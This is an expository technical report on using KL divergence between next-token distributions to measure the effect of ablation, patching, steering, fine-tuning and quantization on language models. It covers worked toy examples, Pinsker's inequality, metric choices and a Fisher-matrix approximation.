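# KL divergence between next-token distributions as a measure of change in language models

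## What does the metric compare, and how is it calculated?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler in 1951, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It suits language models because their output is a probability distribution. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities together are its next-token distribution.

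To learn what part of a model does, researchers often switch it off or replace its output, then look at the model's predictions. The most probable next token may stay the same while the probabilities of thousands of others shift, so comparing only the top predictions can miss much of the change. KL divergence compares the distributions over the whole vocabulary and gives a single number, which is zero if the intervention left the distribution unchanged. It can also be used to compare a model before and after further training.

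### From a hidden state to a distribution

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work uses. The model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum of the embedding and the layer outputs is called the residual stream. Its value at a particular layer is the hidden state, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest.

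Three operations turn the last hidden state into probabilities, and *VISIT* (2023) lists them in order for models such as GPT-2. The first is the final normalisation. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and a learned offset to each entry. Llama 2 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains.

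The second operation is the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalised hidden state by a token's column, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that token's logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and they all sum to one:

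p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

In a toy model, the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the last hidden state is (7, 1). The root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, so RMSNorm (with its learned weights set to one) gives (1.4, 0.2). The unembedding columns are (1.47, −0.55) for A, (0.51, −0.10) for B and (0, 0) for C. The logits are then about 1.95, 0.69 and 0, and the softmax turns them into p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

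### Where the second distribution comes from

The reference distribution, p, normally comes from the unmodified model, and the other distribution, q, from a changed version of that model.

- Ablation replaces the activation of one component (the vector that it outputs) with zero, with its average over many texts, or with some other value, in order to remove the component's contribution.
- Activation patching takes an activation from a run on one input and puts it into the same place in a run on another input.
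- Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength, to the residual stream while the model runs.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further and so changes its weights, which means that q comes from a different model.

Ferrando and colleagues list the KL divergence as a popular way to score the effect of patching, along with the difference in a token's logit or probability. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also uses it to analyse steering in diffusion language models, which revise a text over a series of steps instead of writing it from left to right. It calculates the divergence separately at each step.

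In the toy model, suppose that a component in the last layer had written (6, 0) into the residual stream. Ablating it to zero leaves a hidden state of (1, 1). The root mean square of this vector is 1, so normalisation does not change it, and the logits are about 0.92, 0.41 and 0. The softmax gives q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). No later layers process the altered stream, so q reflects only the loss of the component. If the component had been in an earlier layer, q would also reflect the resulting changes in the later layers' outputs.

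### The definition and its properties

The KL divergence of the changed distribution from the reference is

KL(p||q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

with the sum again over the whole vocabulary. For each token, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, which is the same as log p minus log q. One then averages these logarithms, giving each token the weight that p assigns to it. Natural logarithms give a result in nats and base-2 logarithms give one in bits; a nat is about 1.44 bits.

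The units of KL divergence come from coding theory. The most efficient code for tokens drawn from p gives each token v a codeword of length −log p(v), so common tokens get shorter codewords than rare ones. KL(p||q) is the average extra length per token when tokens drawn from p are encoded with the most efficient code for q instead.

The table works through the toy example. Its last two columns belong to the comparison with the model's loss further below.

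| Token | p | q | log(p/q) | p × log(p/q) | Share of real next tokens, r | r × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 | 0.4 | 0.1346 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4055 | −0.0811 | 0.4 | −0.1622 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6931 | −0.0693 | 0.2 | −0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.0851 | 1 | −0.1662 |

The ablation therefore produces a divergence of about 0.085 nats, or 0.123 bits. A code designed for the ablated model would use, on average, about an eighth of a bit more than necessary for each token drawn from the original model's distribution.

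Two of the three terms in that sum are negative. A term is negative whenever q gives the token a higher probability than p does, but the total is never negative, a result called Gibbs' inequality. To prove it, note that the logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. The negative of the divergence, which is the sum of p · log(q/p), is therefore at most the sum of q − p, which is zero because both distributions add up to one. The two sides are equal only if q matches p for every token, so a divergence of zero means that the distributions are identical.

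KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives KL(q||p) of about 0.092 nats instead of 0.085. The difference is small here but can be very large, and the direction affects what the number means. KL(p||q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under p. Softmax avoids this in principle, since an exponential is never exactly zero.

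Adding the same constant to all the logits does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Logits of 6.95, 5.69 and 5 would give the same p as 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Ferrando and colleagues note that logits therefore have no absolute scale. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, note that adding one fixed vector to all the columns of the unembedding also leaves the probabilities unchanged. A researcher who compared raw logits could find a large change even when the model's predictions were identical.

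### The divergence and the increase in loss

Many studies report the cross-entropy increase, which is easy to mistake for the KL divergence. A model's cross-entropy loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy increase is how much this loss rises after an intervention. It is especially common in work on sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of active learned features. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calls it a key metric for evaluating them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports it together with the KL divergence. The paper uses the increase rather than the loss itself because even a perfect reconstruction would leave the model with its ordinary loss, which is above zero.

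Let r(v) be the share of cases in which token v really comes next. The loss of the original model is −Σ r(v) · log p(v), and the loss of the changed model is −Σ r(v) · log q(v). Subtracting the first from the second gives

cross-entropy increase = Σ r(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

This sum uses the same logarithms as the KL divergence but takes its weights from the text instead of the original model. If the real tokens followed the original model's distribution p exactly, the two quantities would be equal on average, as Nielsen and colleagues state for data that come from the reference model itself. Real text does not follow any model's distribution exactly, and with other weights the sum can be positive or negative.

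In the last column of the table, the real next tokens follow (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The original model was too confident in A, and the ablation happened to reduce that confidence. The loss falls from about 1.247 to 1.081 nats, a drop of 0.166, although the divergence between the two versions is still 0.085. The change in loss equals KL(r||q) − KL(r||p), which here is 0.026 − 0.192 = −0.166, because the ablated model's predictions are closer to the text. An intervention can therefore improve the loss while changing the model, and predictions can change even when the loss stays the same.

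Part of the confusion between the two numbers arises because the text supplies only one next token at each position. At that position, r puts all its weight on that token, and the loss is the KL divergence from r to the model's prediction, which compares one model with the text. The divergence between two versions of the model compares their predictions with each other, so it does not depend on which token comes next. In the example, the loss at that position rises by 0.336 if A comes next and falls by 0.693 if C does, but the divergence between the two versions is 0.085 in either case.

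In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 Small on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. When they removed the original token embedding from the residual stream after the first layer, the average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044. This gain is too small to justify calling the result a better model. But the loss could change only if some predictions changed, so the average divergence must have been above zero.

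McDougall and colleagues mainly studied a single attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. This head lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text and that earlier layers predict again. It reduces the model's loss on average, but they found that it made almost as many individual predictions worse as it improved. These improvements and harms partly cancel when changes in loss are averaged, but KL divergences cannot cancel because they are never negative. McDougall and colleagues describe the loss as capturing how useful the head is to the model, and the KL divergence as capturing how much the head affects the output, "good or bad".

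The choice of metric changed their results considerably. To test their explanation of the head, they removed everything it does except the mechanism they had proposed, and measured how much of its effect remained. This was 76.9% by KL divergence, 82% by the net change in loss and only 45% by the absolute size of the loss changes. They attributed part of the disagreement to improbable tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the other tokens share the difference in proportion to their own probabilities, the loss rises by 2.3 nats at a position where that token comes next. The KL divergence there is only about 0.0014 nats, because p gives the token almost no weight.

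### The measuring procedure

To measure the divergence, researchers run the original and changed models on the same tokens and record each model's next-token distribution at every position. The formula gives one divergence per position, and researchers usually average these values over all positions and texts. The calculation requires both models' full sets of probabilities but no correct answers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), for instance, measures each of 303 ablations of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-410M, a small open model, by the exact divergence over the full vocabulary.

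Both versions of the model have to receive the same tokens. If each generated its own continuation, the two texts would soon differ, and the distributions would then differ partly because of the different contexts. Feeding a model a fixed text instead of its own output is called teacher forcing.

EleutherAI, a research group, collected the predictions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 100 sequences of 64 tokens each. It then replaced the activations at layer 11 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them and collected the predictions again. It calculated the cross-entropy loss of the second set of predictions and their KL divergence from the original set. McDougall and colleagues likewise calculated KL(p||q) on each prompt, with p from the intact model, and averaged the results over OpenWebText.

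Some studies keep the procedure but change the formula or the way they summarize the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence that compares p and q each with the midpoint between them. It records the largest value in a run as well as the mean. This helps when an intervention completely changes one prediction in a hundred and leaves the rest alone, because the mean can then be small. An average over fixed text also differs from the divergence between distributions over whole continuations. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) breaks that divergence down into a sum of expected per-token divergences, with the preceding tokens drawn from the reference model.

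## What does a value mean, and does the direction matter?

Swapping the two distributions in the toy example changed the divergence only from 0.085 to 0.092 nats, but the gap can be much wider. Suppose that a vocabulary has two tokens, and that one model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while another gives each of them 0.5. With the confident model as the reference, the divergence is

0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

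With the undecided model as the reference, it is

0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

The second token accounts for most of the difference. Its probability differs by a factor of 50 between the two models, and the logarithm of that ratio has a weight of 0.5 in the second sum but 0.01 in the first. If the confident model gave this token a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the second sum would rise to 3.91 nats. The second sum has no upper limit, whereas the first cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats.

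### Forward and reverse divergence

The forward divergence, KL(p||q), is large when q gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The reverse divergence, KL(q||p), is large when q gives substantial probability to tokens that are very unlikely under p.

Most interpretability research puts the unmodified model first, because the aim is to measure how well a changed model preserves the original's predictions. This order, called the forward divergence, gives the most weight to the tokens that the original is most likely to produce. Mechanistic Validity's *D03 — KL Divergence*, a guide to testing circuits (sets of components that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour), follows this convention. According to the guide, the forward divergence does not penalise a circuit for giving high probability to tokens that the full model gives very low probability.

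The forward divergence does increase when a circuit adds probability to tokens that the full model almost rules out, because that probability has to come from other tokens. Suppose the circuit gives these tokens a combined 10% and lowers all the others in proportion. The forward divergence is then about 0.1 nats, whether the full model gave them a combined probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The reverse divergence is 0.37 nats in the first case and 2.44 in the second. A researcher who worries about such outputs should report both directions.

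The reverse divergence is common in distillation, the training of a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It averages over the student's own distribution, which makes it attractive when the student is trained on text it generated, as *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes. *Choosy Babies Need One Coach* (2024) mentions its use in imitation learning and in variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to one that is hard to calculate.

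In training, the direction affects the resulting model. If a student is too small to match its teacher everywhere, minimising the forward divergence tends to spread the student's probability over everything plausible under the teacher. Minimising the reverse divergence tends to concentrate it on one likely option and neglect the rest. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls these behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking.

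*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the two directions for a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters and a student with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy loss was 2.42 nats when trained with the forward divergence and 2.70 with the reverse. This test somewhat favours the forward direction because cross-entropy loss, like the forward divergence, rises steeply when a model gives little probability to a token that occurs.

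The difference also depends on the teacher. A mathematical analysis in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that the two objectives become equivalent as the teacher's distribution becomes flat. Their values can still differ when the student's distribution is far from flat, as the two-token example shows.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on how far the probabilities themselves can differ. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

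TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. In the toy example, where p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it is 0.2, and the set that attains it contains only token A. Pinsker's inequality states that

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p||q) / 2 )

For the toy example the right-hand side is about 0.206, so the limit is close to the true value.

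To prove the inequality, merge the vocabulary into two groups: the tokens that are more likely under p, and all the rest. Merging cannot increase the divergence, and it leaves the total variation unchanged. If p gives the first group a probability of a and q gives it b, the total variation is a − b. It remains to show that

a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≥ 2(a − b)²

The left side minus the right side is zero when b equals a, and its derivative with respect to b is (b − a) · (1/(b(1 − b)) − 4). The second factor is never negative, because b(1 − b) is at most ¼. The difference between the sides therefore falls as b increases towards a and grows as b increases past a, so it is never negative.

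The inequality also limits the change in any score between 0 and 1. Let s(v) be the score of token v. For example, s could be 1 for tokens that begin a refusal and 0 for all others, in which case its mean is the probability that the model starts to refuse. The difference between the two models' mean scores is

Σ s(v) · ( p(v) − q(v) )

Only tokens with p(v) greater than q(v) can add a positive amount, so the sum is largest when s is 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. That maximum is the total variation. Swapping p and q gives the same limit in the other direction. The two means therefore differ by at most √(KL/2), a bound that *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) uses to limit errors in interval probabilities.

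By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 nats means that no event's probability can change by more than √0.005, or about 0.071. If the original model starts a refusal with probability 0.60 at some position, the changed model does so with a probability between about 0.53 and 0.67. The actual change can come close to this limit. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) shows this with two outcomes whose probabilities shift slightly away from one half. If p is (0.57, 0.43) and q is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.0098 nats and the first probability differs by 0.07.

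The bound also holds for averages over many positions, with the mean divergence under the square root, although individual positions can change by more. It gives no information once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because the limit is then 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead uses √(1 − e^(−KL)) as the limit, which is 0.93 at 2 nats. Bounding the change in a score on a whole response requires the divergence between distributions over responses. A hundred tokens with an expected 0.01 nats each add up to 1 nat, which raises the limit from 0.071 to 0.71.

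A small change in a score, however, does not imply a small divergence. A score may give the same value to tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot. Even if every possible score changes by at most 0.01, the divergence can be large. If p is (0.99, 0.01) and q moves almost all of the second token's probability to the first, the total variation stays just under 0.01, but the divergence grows without limit as q's second probability approaches zero. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) notes that, for this reason, total variation gives no general upper bound on KL divergence, but it cites a bound that holds under some conditions and depends on the smallest probability in q.

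### Other ways to compare the outputs

The table compares the divergence with four other measures, using the toy example. Each one discards some information that the divergence keeps.

| Measure | Range | Toy value | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p\|\|q) | 0 to infinity | 0.085 | Which tokens changed |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | The ratio between a token's two probabilities |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to 0.69 | 0.022 | Which model is the reference, and the size of extreme ratios |
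| Top-1 agreement | 0 to 100% | 100% | Everything except the most probable token |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 to 100% | 100% | The order and probabilities of the top two, and all other tokens |

Total variation treats a fall in a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.49 the same as a fall from 0.0101 to 0.0001, although the second makes the token about a hundred times rarer.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p||m) and KL(q||m) for the midpoint m of p and q, is always finite. When p and q are similar, as in the toy example, it is about a quarter of the KL divergence. Mechanistic Validity suggests that a Jensen–Shannon divergence far below the KL divergence indicates that a circuit has dropped tokens that are likely under the full model, but only a ratio much smaller than a quarter is informative.

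Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most probable token. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most probable tokens that appear in both models' lists. Both are easy to understand, but they can miss large changes and exaggerate small ones. In the toy example both equal 1, although A's lead over B has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. If a change turns (0.51, 0.49) into (0.49, 0.51), top-1 agreement drops to zero at that position, even though the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The logit distance compares the scores before the softmax and gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones.

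### What counts as small?

Published thresholds do not settle what a value means. Mechanistic Validity describes a mean divergence below 0.01 nats as a near-perfect match and 0.01 to 0.1 as the sign of a good circuit, but reports no experiments to support these limits. Modular's *Logit comparison*, the documentation for its model-running software, also suggests a limit of 0.01, but typically for the largest divergence at any position rather than the mean. It tells users to decide for themselves what is significant.

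No threshold could suit every purpose, because the same divergence can accompany very different changes. Suppose an intervention lowers one token's probability from 0.999 to 0.99 and makes every other token ten times as likely. The divergence is only about 0.007 nats, but the change could matter a great deal if the model's rare errors are harmful. The mean divergence also depends on the text, because positions where both versions of the model give nearly all the probability to the same token usually add almost nothing to it.

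A value is easier to judge next to the divergence that some other, familiar change produces. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated it for many pairs of models on 10,000 texts. They reported the results in bits per byte of text:

- Saved versions of the Pythia models that were 1,000 training steps apart typically differed by 0.05 to 0.1 early in training and 0.01 to 0.05 later.
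- Training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed ended about 0.1 apart.
- Pythia models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7.
- A model before and after fine-tuning differed by a median of 0.40.
- Randomly chosen models of the same type differed by a median of 0.95, and models chosen across all types by 2.2.

A difference of 0.1 bits per byte is therefore large for neighbouring points in one training run and small for unrelated models. These values are not directly comparable to the per-token divergences in this report. If a token averages four bytes, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.28 nats per token. But even after this conversion, the methods differ, because Kishino and colleagues estimated the divergence from the total probabilities that models assigned to whole texts rather than from the full next-token distributions.

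*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token distributions across five training runs of each of five Pythia models, the largest with 410 million parameters, on a sample of 4,662 tokens. Even this baseline divergence between runs varied with the text. Among the paper's example tokens, it was 0.01 to 0.07 at the lowest, about 0.41 in the middle and 1.3 to 2.9 at the highest. Runs agreed more closely where the next token was frequent or a function word such as "the". For infrequent tokens, runs were further apart at the end of training than at the start.

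The divergence between seeds also depends on the stage of training. The runs first became more alike, then moved sharply apart between steps 256 and 2,000, even as each one improved at predicting text. The larger models later grew more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. A comparison between seeds is a useful baseline for how much two equally good models can differ, if it uses the same text and model size.

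For an intervention on activations, a random change of equal size is often a more informative comparison. If moving a hidden state along a chosen direction produces no more divergence than moving it equally far in random directions, the result is no evidence that the chosen direction is special. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) includes such a comparison. The researchers gradually moved GPT-2's activations towards random activations, activations the model had produced itself, or activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features. The divergence rose sharply only after they had replaced more than 40% of the original activation. A small divergence after a modest change can therefore reflect the model's general tolerance of noise.

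Full ablation provides a high reference point for comparison. If removing a component produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and editing it produces 0.05, the edit has a tenth of the effect by this measure. Normalised circuit scores make the same kind of comparison. Full ablation is not a true maximum, though, because replacing the component's output with a misleading activation can do more damage than removing it.

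### Choices that change the number

llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models, includes a tool that compares two versions of a model. Its main use is to check the effects of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The tool's documentation in the official repository, llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, describes the procedure. The user runs the 16-bit model over a text, normally the test portion of Wikitext-2, saves all of its logits in a file and then compares the quantized model with them.

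The documentation gives these results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The last column shows the largest fall, at any position, in the probability of the token that actually came next.

| Format | Mean divergence (nats) | Same top token | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 0.0014 | 97.7% | 24 |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 68 |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 0.0313 | 91.9% | 99 |
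| 2-bit (q2_K) | 0.4451 | 71.1% | 100 |

A small mean divergence can include large changes at individual positions. In the 4-bit result, the mean is 0.031 nats, but at one position the probability of the next token fell by almost 99 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence there was at least 1.9 nats, more than 60 times the mean. With the same format, Llama 2 7B had a mean of only 0.013 nats, so a threshold may not transfer between models even when the type of quantization is the same.

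Upper quantiles and the maximum help reveal such cases. llama.cpp reports them for a comparison between two 16-bit number formats, again with Llama 3 8B. The median was 0.000013 nats, the mean 0.000025, the 99.9th percentile 0.0008 and the maximum 0.012. The maximum exceeds Modular's suggested limit of 0.01, although the two versions had the same top token at 99.7% of positions. Modular's example checks only 15 positions, and the maximum tends to grow with the number of positions. According to Modular's documentation, a high maximum with a low mean indicates an isolated difference, while high values of both indicate a systematic one.

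The mean also depends on which positions are included. According to its source code, llama.cpp's *perplexity* tool counts only the second half of each window of text, so the model always has plenty of context before a prediction counts. A 512-token window gives 255 counted positions. Modular's example instead compares two versions of a model on the first five tokens generated after each prompt, and gives both versions the tokens that one of them chose. If an intervention affects only a model's answer, including a long prompt in the average will make the effect look smaller.

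KL divergence depends on the sampling temperature applied before the comparison. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes a distribution more peaked, and dividing by one above 1 makes it flatter. In the toy example, the divergence is 0.025 nats at temperature 2, 0.085 at 1 and 0.173 at 0.5. At 0.1 it falls to about 0.006, because both versions put almost all their probability on token A. If their top tokens differed, the divergence would grow without limit as the temperature approached zero.

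Researchers sometimes keep only the most probable tokens to save memory and computation, an approximation that *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* mentions for distillation. The result depends on how they treat the omitted tokens. In the toy example, summing only the terms for A and B gives 0.154 nats, compared with 0.085 for the full divergence. Rescaling each model's probabilities for A and B to sum to one gives 0.054. A safer method groups all the omitted tokens into a single "other" category, which can understate the divergence but never overstate it. Truncating each model's own token list before sampling makes the divergence infinite if q drops a token that p keeps.

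Smoothing avoids infinite values by adding a little probability to every token. Modular multiplies each probability by 1 − Nε and then adds ε, where N is the vocabulary size and ε is 10⁻¹⁰ in its example. This hardly changes the divergence between similar distributions, but ε can determine the result when q gives a token zero probability. If p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (1, 0), the smoothed divergence is about 10.8 nats with an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ and 6.2 nats with an ε of 10⁻⁶.

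Numerical precision limits how small a difference a study can detect. llama.cpp saves the reference logits in a compressed 16-bit form. When its developers compared the 16-bit Llama 3 model with its own saved logits, this compression alone produced a mean divergence of 0.00055 nats, about 40% of the value for the 8-bit model. The comparison between number formats, which used another version of the program and different hardware, contained slightly negative divergences, down to −0.00006, which can only be numerical error. Modular converts the logits to 64-bit numbers before calculating the divergence, which reduces rounding errors in the sum but cannot restore precision lost in the model's calculations.

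The llama.cpp documentation cautions that its numbers are not directly comparable with those of other projects. For 8-bit quantization, Kishino and colleagues reported a median of 0.44 bits per byte, or roughly 1.2 nats per token at four bytes per token, which is about 900 times llama.cpp's figure for Llama 3. The two projects used different models, quantization methods and ways of estimating the divergence, and the published figures are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

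## How does a small change in a hidden state show up in the divergence?

Two changes of equal length in a hidden state can produce very different divergences. The divergence depends on how the later layers, the unembedding and the softmax transform each change, and on how concentrated the next-token distribution was beforehand.

### From logits to nats

Suppose that an intervention adds d(v) to the logit of each token v. The softmax then multiplies each token's probability by exp(d(v)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

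q(v) = p(v) · exp(d(v)) / E[exp(d)]

Here E is the average over the vocabulary, with p as the weights. Taking the logarithm of p(v)/q(v) and averaging it under p gives an exact formula:

KL(p||q) = log E[exp(d)] − E[d]

Adding a constant to every d(v) increases both terms by that constant, so the divergence stays the same, as it should. If the logit changes are small, the first term is approximately E[d] plus half the variance of d under p. The averages cancel, leaving

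KL(p||q) ≈ ½ Var(d)

In the toy example, the ablation lowered A's logit by about 1.03 and B's by 0.29, and left C's unchanged. Half the variance of these changes gives an estimate of 0.076 nats, and the true divergence is 0.085. The next term in the expansion is a sixth of the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the changes are. Adding it raises the estimate to 0.086.

The reverse divergence has the same leading term, half the variance of the logit change, and differs only from the third-order term onwards, so the choice of direction matters little for small logit changes. Doubling a small change roughly quadruples the divergence. The slope is zero at zero change, which is a problem for attribution methods that rely on gradients.

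The variance depends on the model's confidence. If only one token's logit changes, by an amount ε, and that token has probability π, the variance is π(1 − π)ε² and the divergence is about half that. Raising the logit by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.00125 nats when the token has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.00005 nats when it has a probability of 0.99. The logit would have to change by about 0.5 to produce 0.00125 nats in the second case.

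Confident positions can therefore hide changes, and a low divergence on very predictable text is weak evidence that the hidden states stayed the same.

### The Fisher matrix

Let W be the unembedding, now arranged with one row w(v) for each token, and let δ be a small change in the normalised last hidden state. The logit of token v changes by the dot product of w(v) and δ. The variance of these changes is δᵀHδ, where

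H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

and diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. H is the covariance of the unembedding rows when tokens are drawn from p, and statisticians know it as the Fisher information matrix. The divergence is then

KL(p||q) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

In the toy model, the matrix H has 0.285 and 0.050 on its diagonal and −0.118 off it. Moving the normalised state by 0.1 in the direction (0.92, −0.38) raises A's logit by 0.157 and gives a divergence of about 0.0017 nats. Moving it the same distance in the direction (0.38, 0.92) changes no logit by more than about 0.010 and gives a divergence of about 0.000004 nats, roughly 450 times smaller.

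Real models have many more dimensions, but a few directions account for much of the effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* is a September 2026 preprint by Dario Picozzi, a physicist at University College London, and the source of the earlier example of 303 feature ablations. Picozzi found that, across six models, the five most sensitive directions of the last hidden state accounted for 55% of the total sensitivity on natural text.

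A change at an earlier layer reaches the last hidden state only after the layers in between have transformed it. For a small change δ, the result is approximately Jδ. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the normalised last hidden state with respect to the earlier one. Substituting Jδ into the formula above gives

KL(p||q) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback of the Fisher matrix to the earlier layer. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, counts this construction among well-established mathematical tools. Storing G would be impractical in a large model, but a program can multiply G by a vector without storing it. The program computes how the vector changes the final state, multiplies that change by H, and backpropagates the result to the earlier layer.

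Several kinds of change have little or no effect on the divergence:

- Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect.
- Slightly changing the logits of tokens with almost no probability has almost no effect.
- Lengthening the last hidden state without changing its direction has no effect in a model with RMSNorm, which divides by the length. In the toy model, (14, 2) gives the same prediction as (7, 1).
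- A change at an earlier layer has no effect to second order if the later layers cancel or ignore it, so that Jδ is zero.

A small change in a direction that has no effect on the next-token prediction can still alter a prediction several tokens later, because attention lets later positions read from the same residual stream. G doesn't capture this effect because it describes the prediction at only one position. A larger step in the same direction might also affect the current prediction, because both J and H change as the hidden state moves.

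Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of a vector's entries, does not reflect any of this. It also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we multiply every hidden state at some layer by an invertible matrix and insert the inverse matrix just before the next layer, the model makes the same predictions, but the distances between its hidden states can change. The value of δᵀGδ stays the same because G changes to compensate for the change in δ.

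### How well the approximation predicts real changes

Picozzi tested the formula in 11 models from six families, with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. He made small changes to hidden states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, 99 cases in all. For each case, he calculated ½ δᵀGδ from the unmodified model and compared it with the measured divergence. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The prediction had no adjustable constant that could have improved the match.

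The agreement is good, but the formula has to hold for sufficiently small changes, so the test mainly confirms that the calculation works in real networks and that these changes were small enough. It doesn't show how well the formula predicts the effects of a typical ablation.

The 303 ablations of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-410M are closer to ordinary practice, since each one sets an active feature to zero. The predicted divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted values are the right size, and removing one of the 32 features active at a token is still a modest intervention.

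Picozzi also compared the output geometry of ten models, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (another alternative to the transformer). For every pair among 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia, he calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between each model's two next-token distributions. The square of this distance is about twice the KL divergence when the distributions are similar. He then checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest apart.

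The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. With cosine distances between hidden states instead, it was 0.62 for the middle layer and 0.61 for the last. The method compares distances within each model, so it works even when the models have different vocabularies.

Models trained to predict similar text should largely agree on which contexts call for similar predictions, so the high figure for outputs is not surprising. The lower figures depend partly on cosine distance, which a change of coordinates can alter without affecting any prediction. The 0.88 figure does not mean that the models made nearly the same predictions, since Picozzi found substantial differences on individual contexts among models with the same tokenizer. Even if the models' outputs agreed closely, their representations could still differ.

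Picozzi's code and derived data are available only on request, which makes his results harder to check. But the models are public, so other researchers could repeat the 99-case test from the published method. Until a separate test supports them, the exact figures for agreement warrant more caution than the formula, which follows from the mathematics.

### Two ways to interpolate

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from another way of writing the exact formula. Let x be the normalised last hidden state and x′ its changed value. Let A(x) be the logarithm of the total by which the softmax divides. Then

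KL(p||q) = A(x′) − A(x) − ∇A(x) · (x′ − x)

The difference A(x′) − A(x) equals log E[exp(d)], and the last term equals E[d]. A curves upwards, and the divergence is the height of A at x′ above its tangent plane at x, a gap known as a Bregman divergence. H is the curvature of A at x, so it appears in the approximation for small changes.

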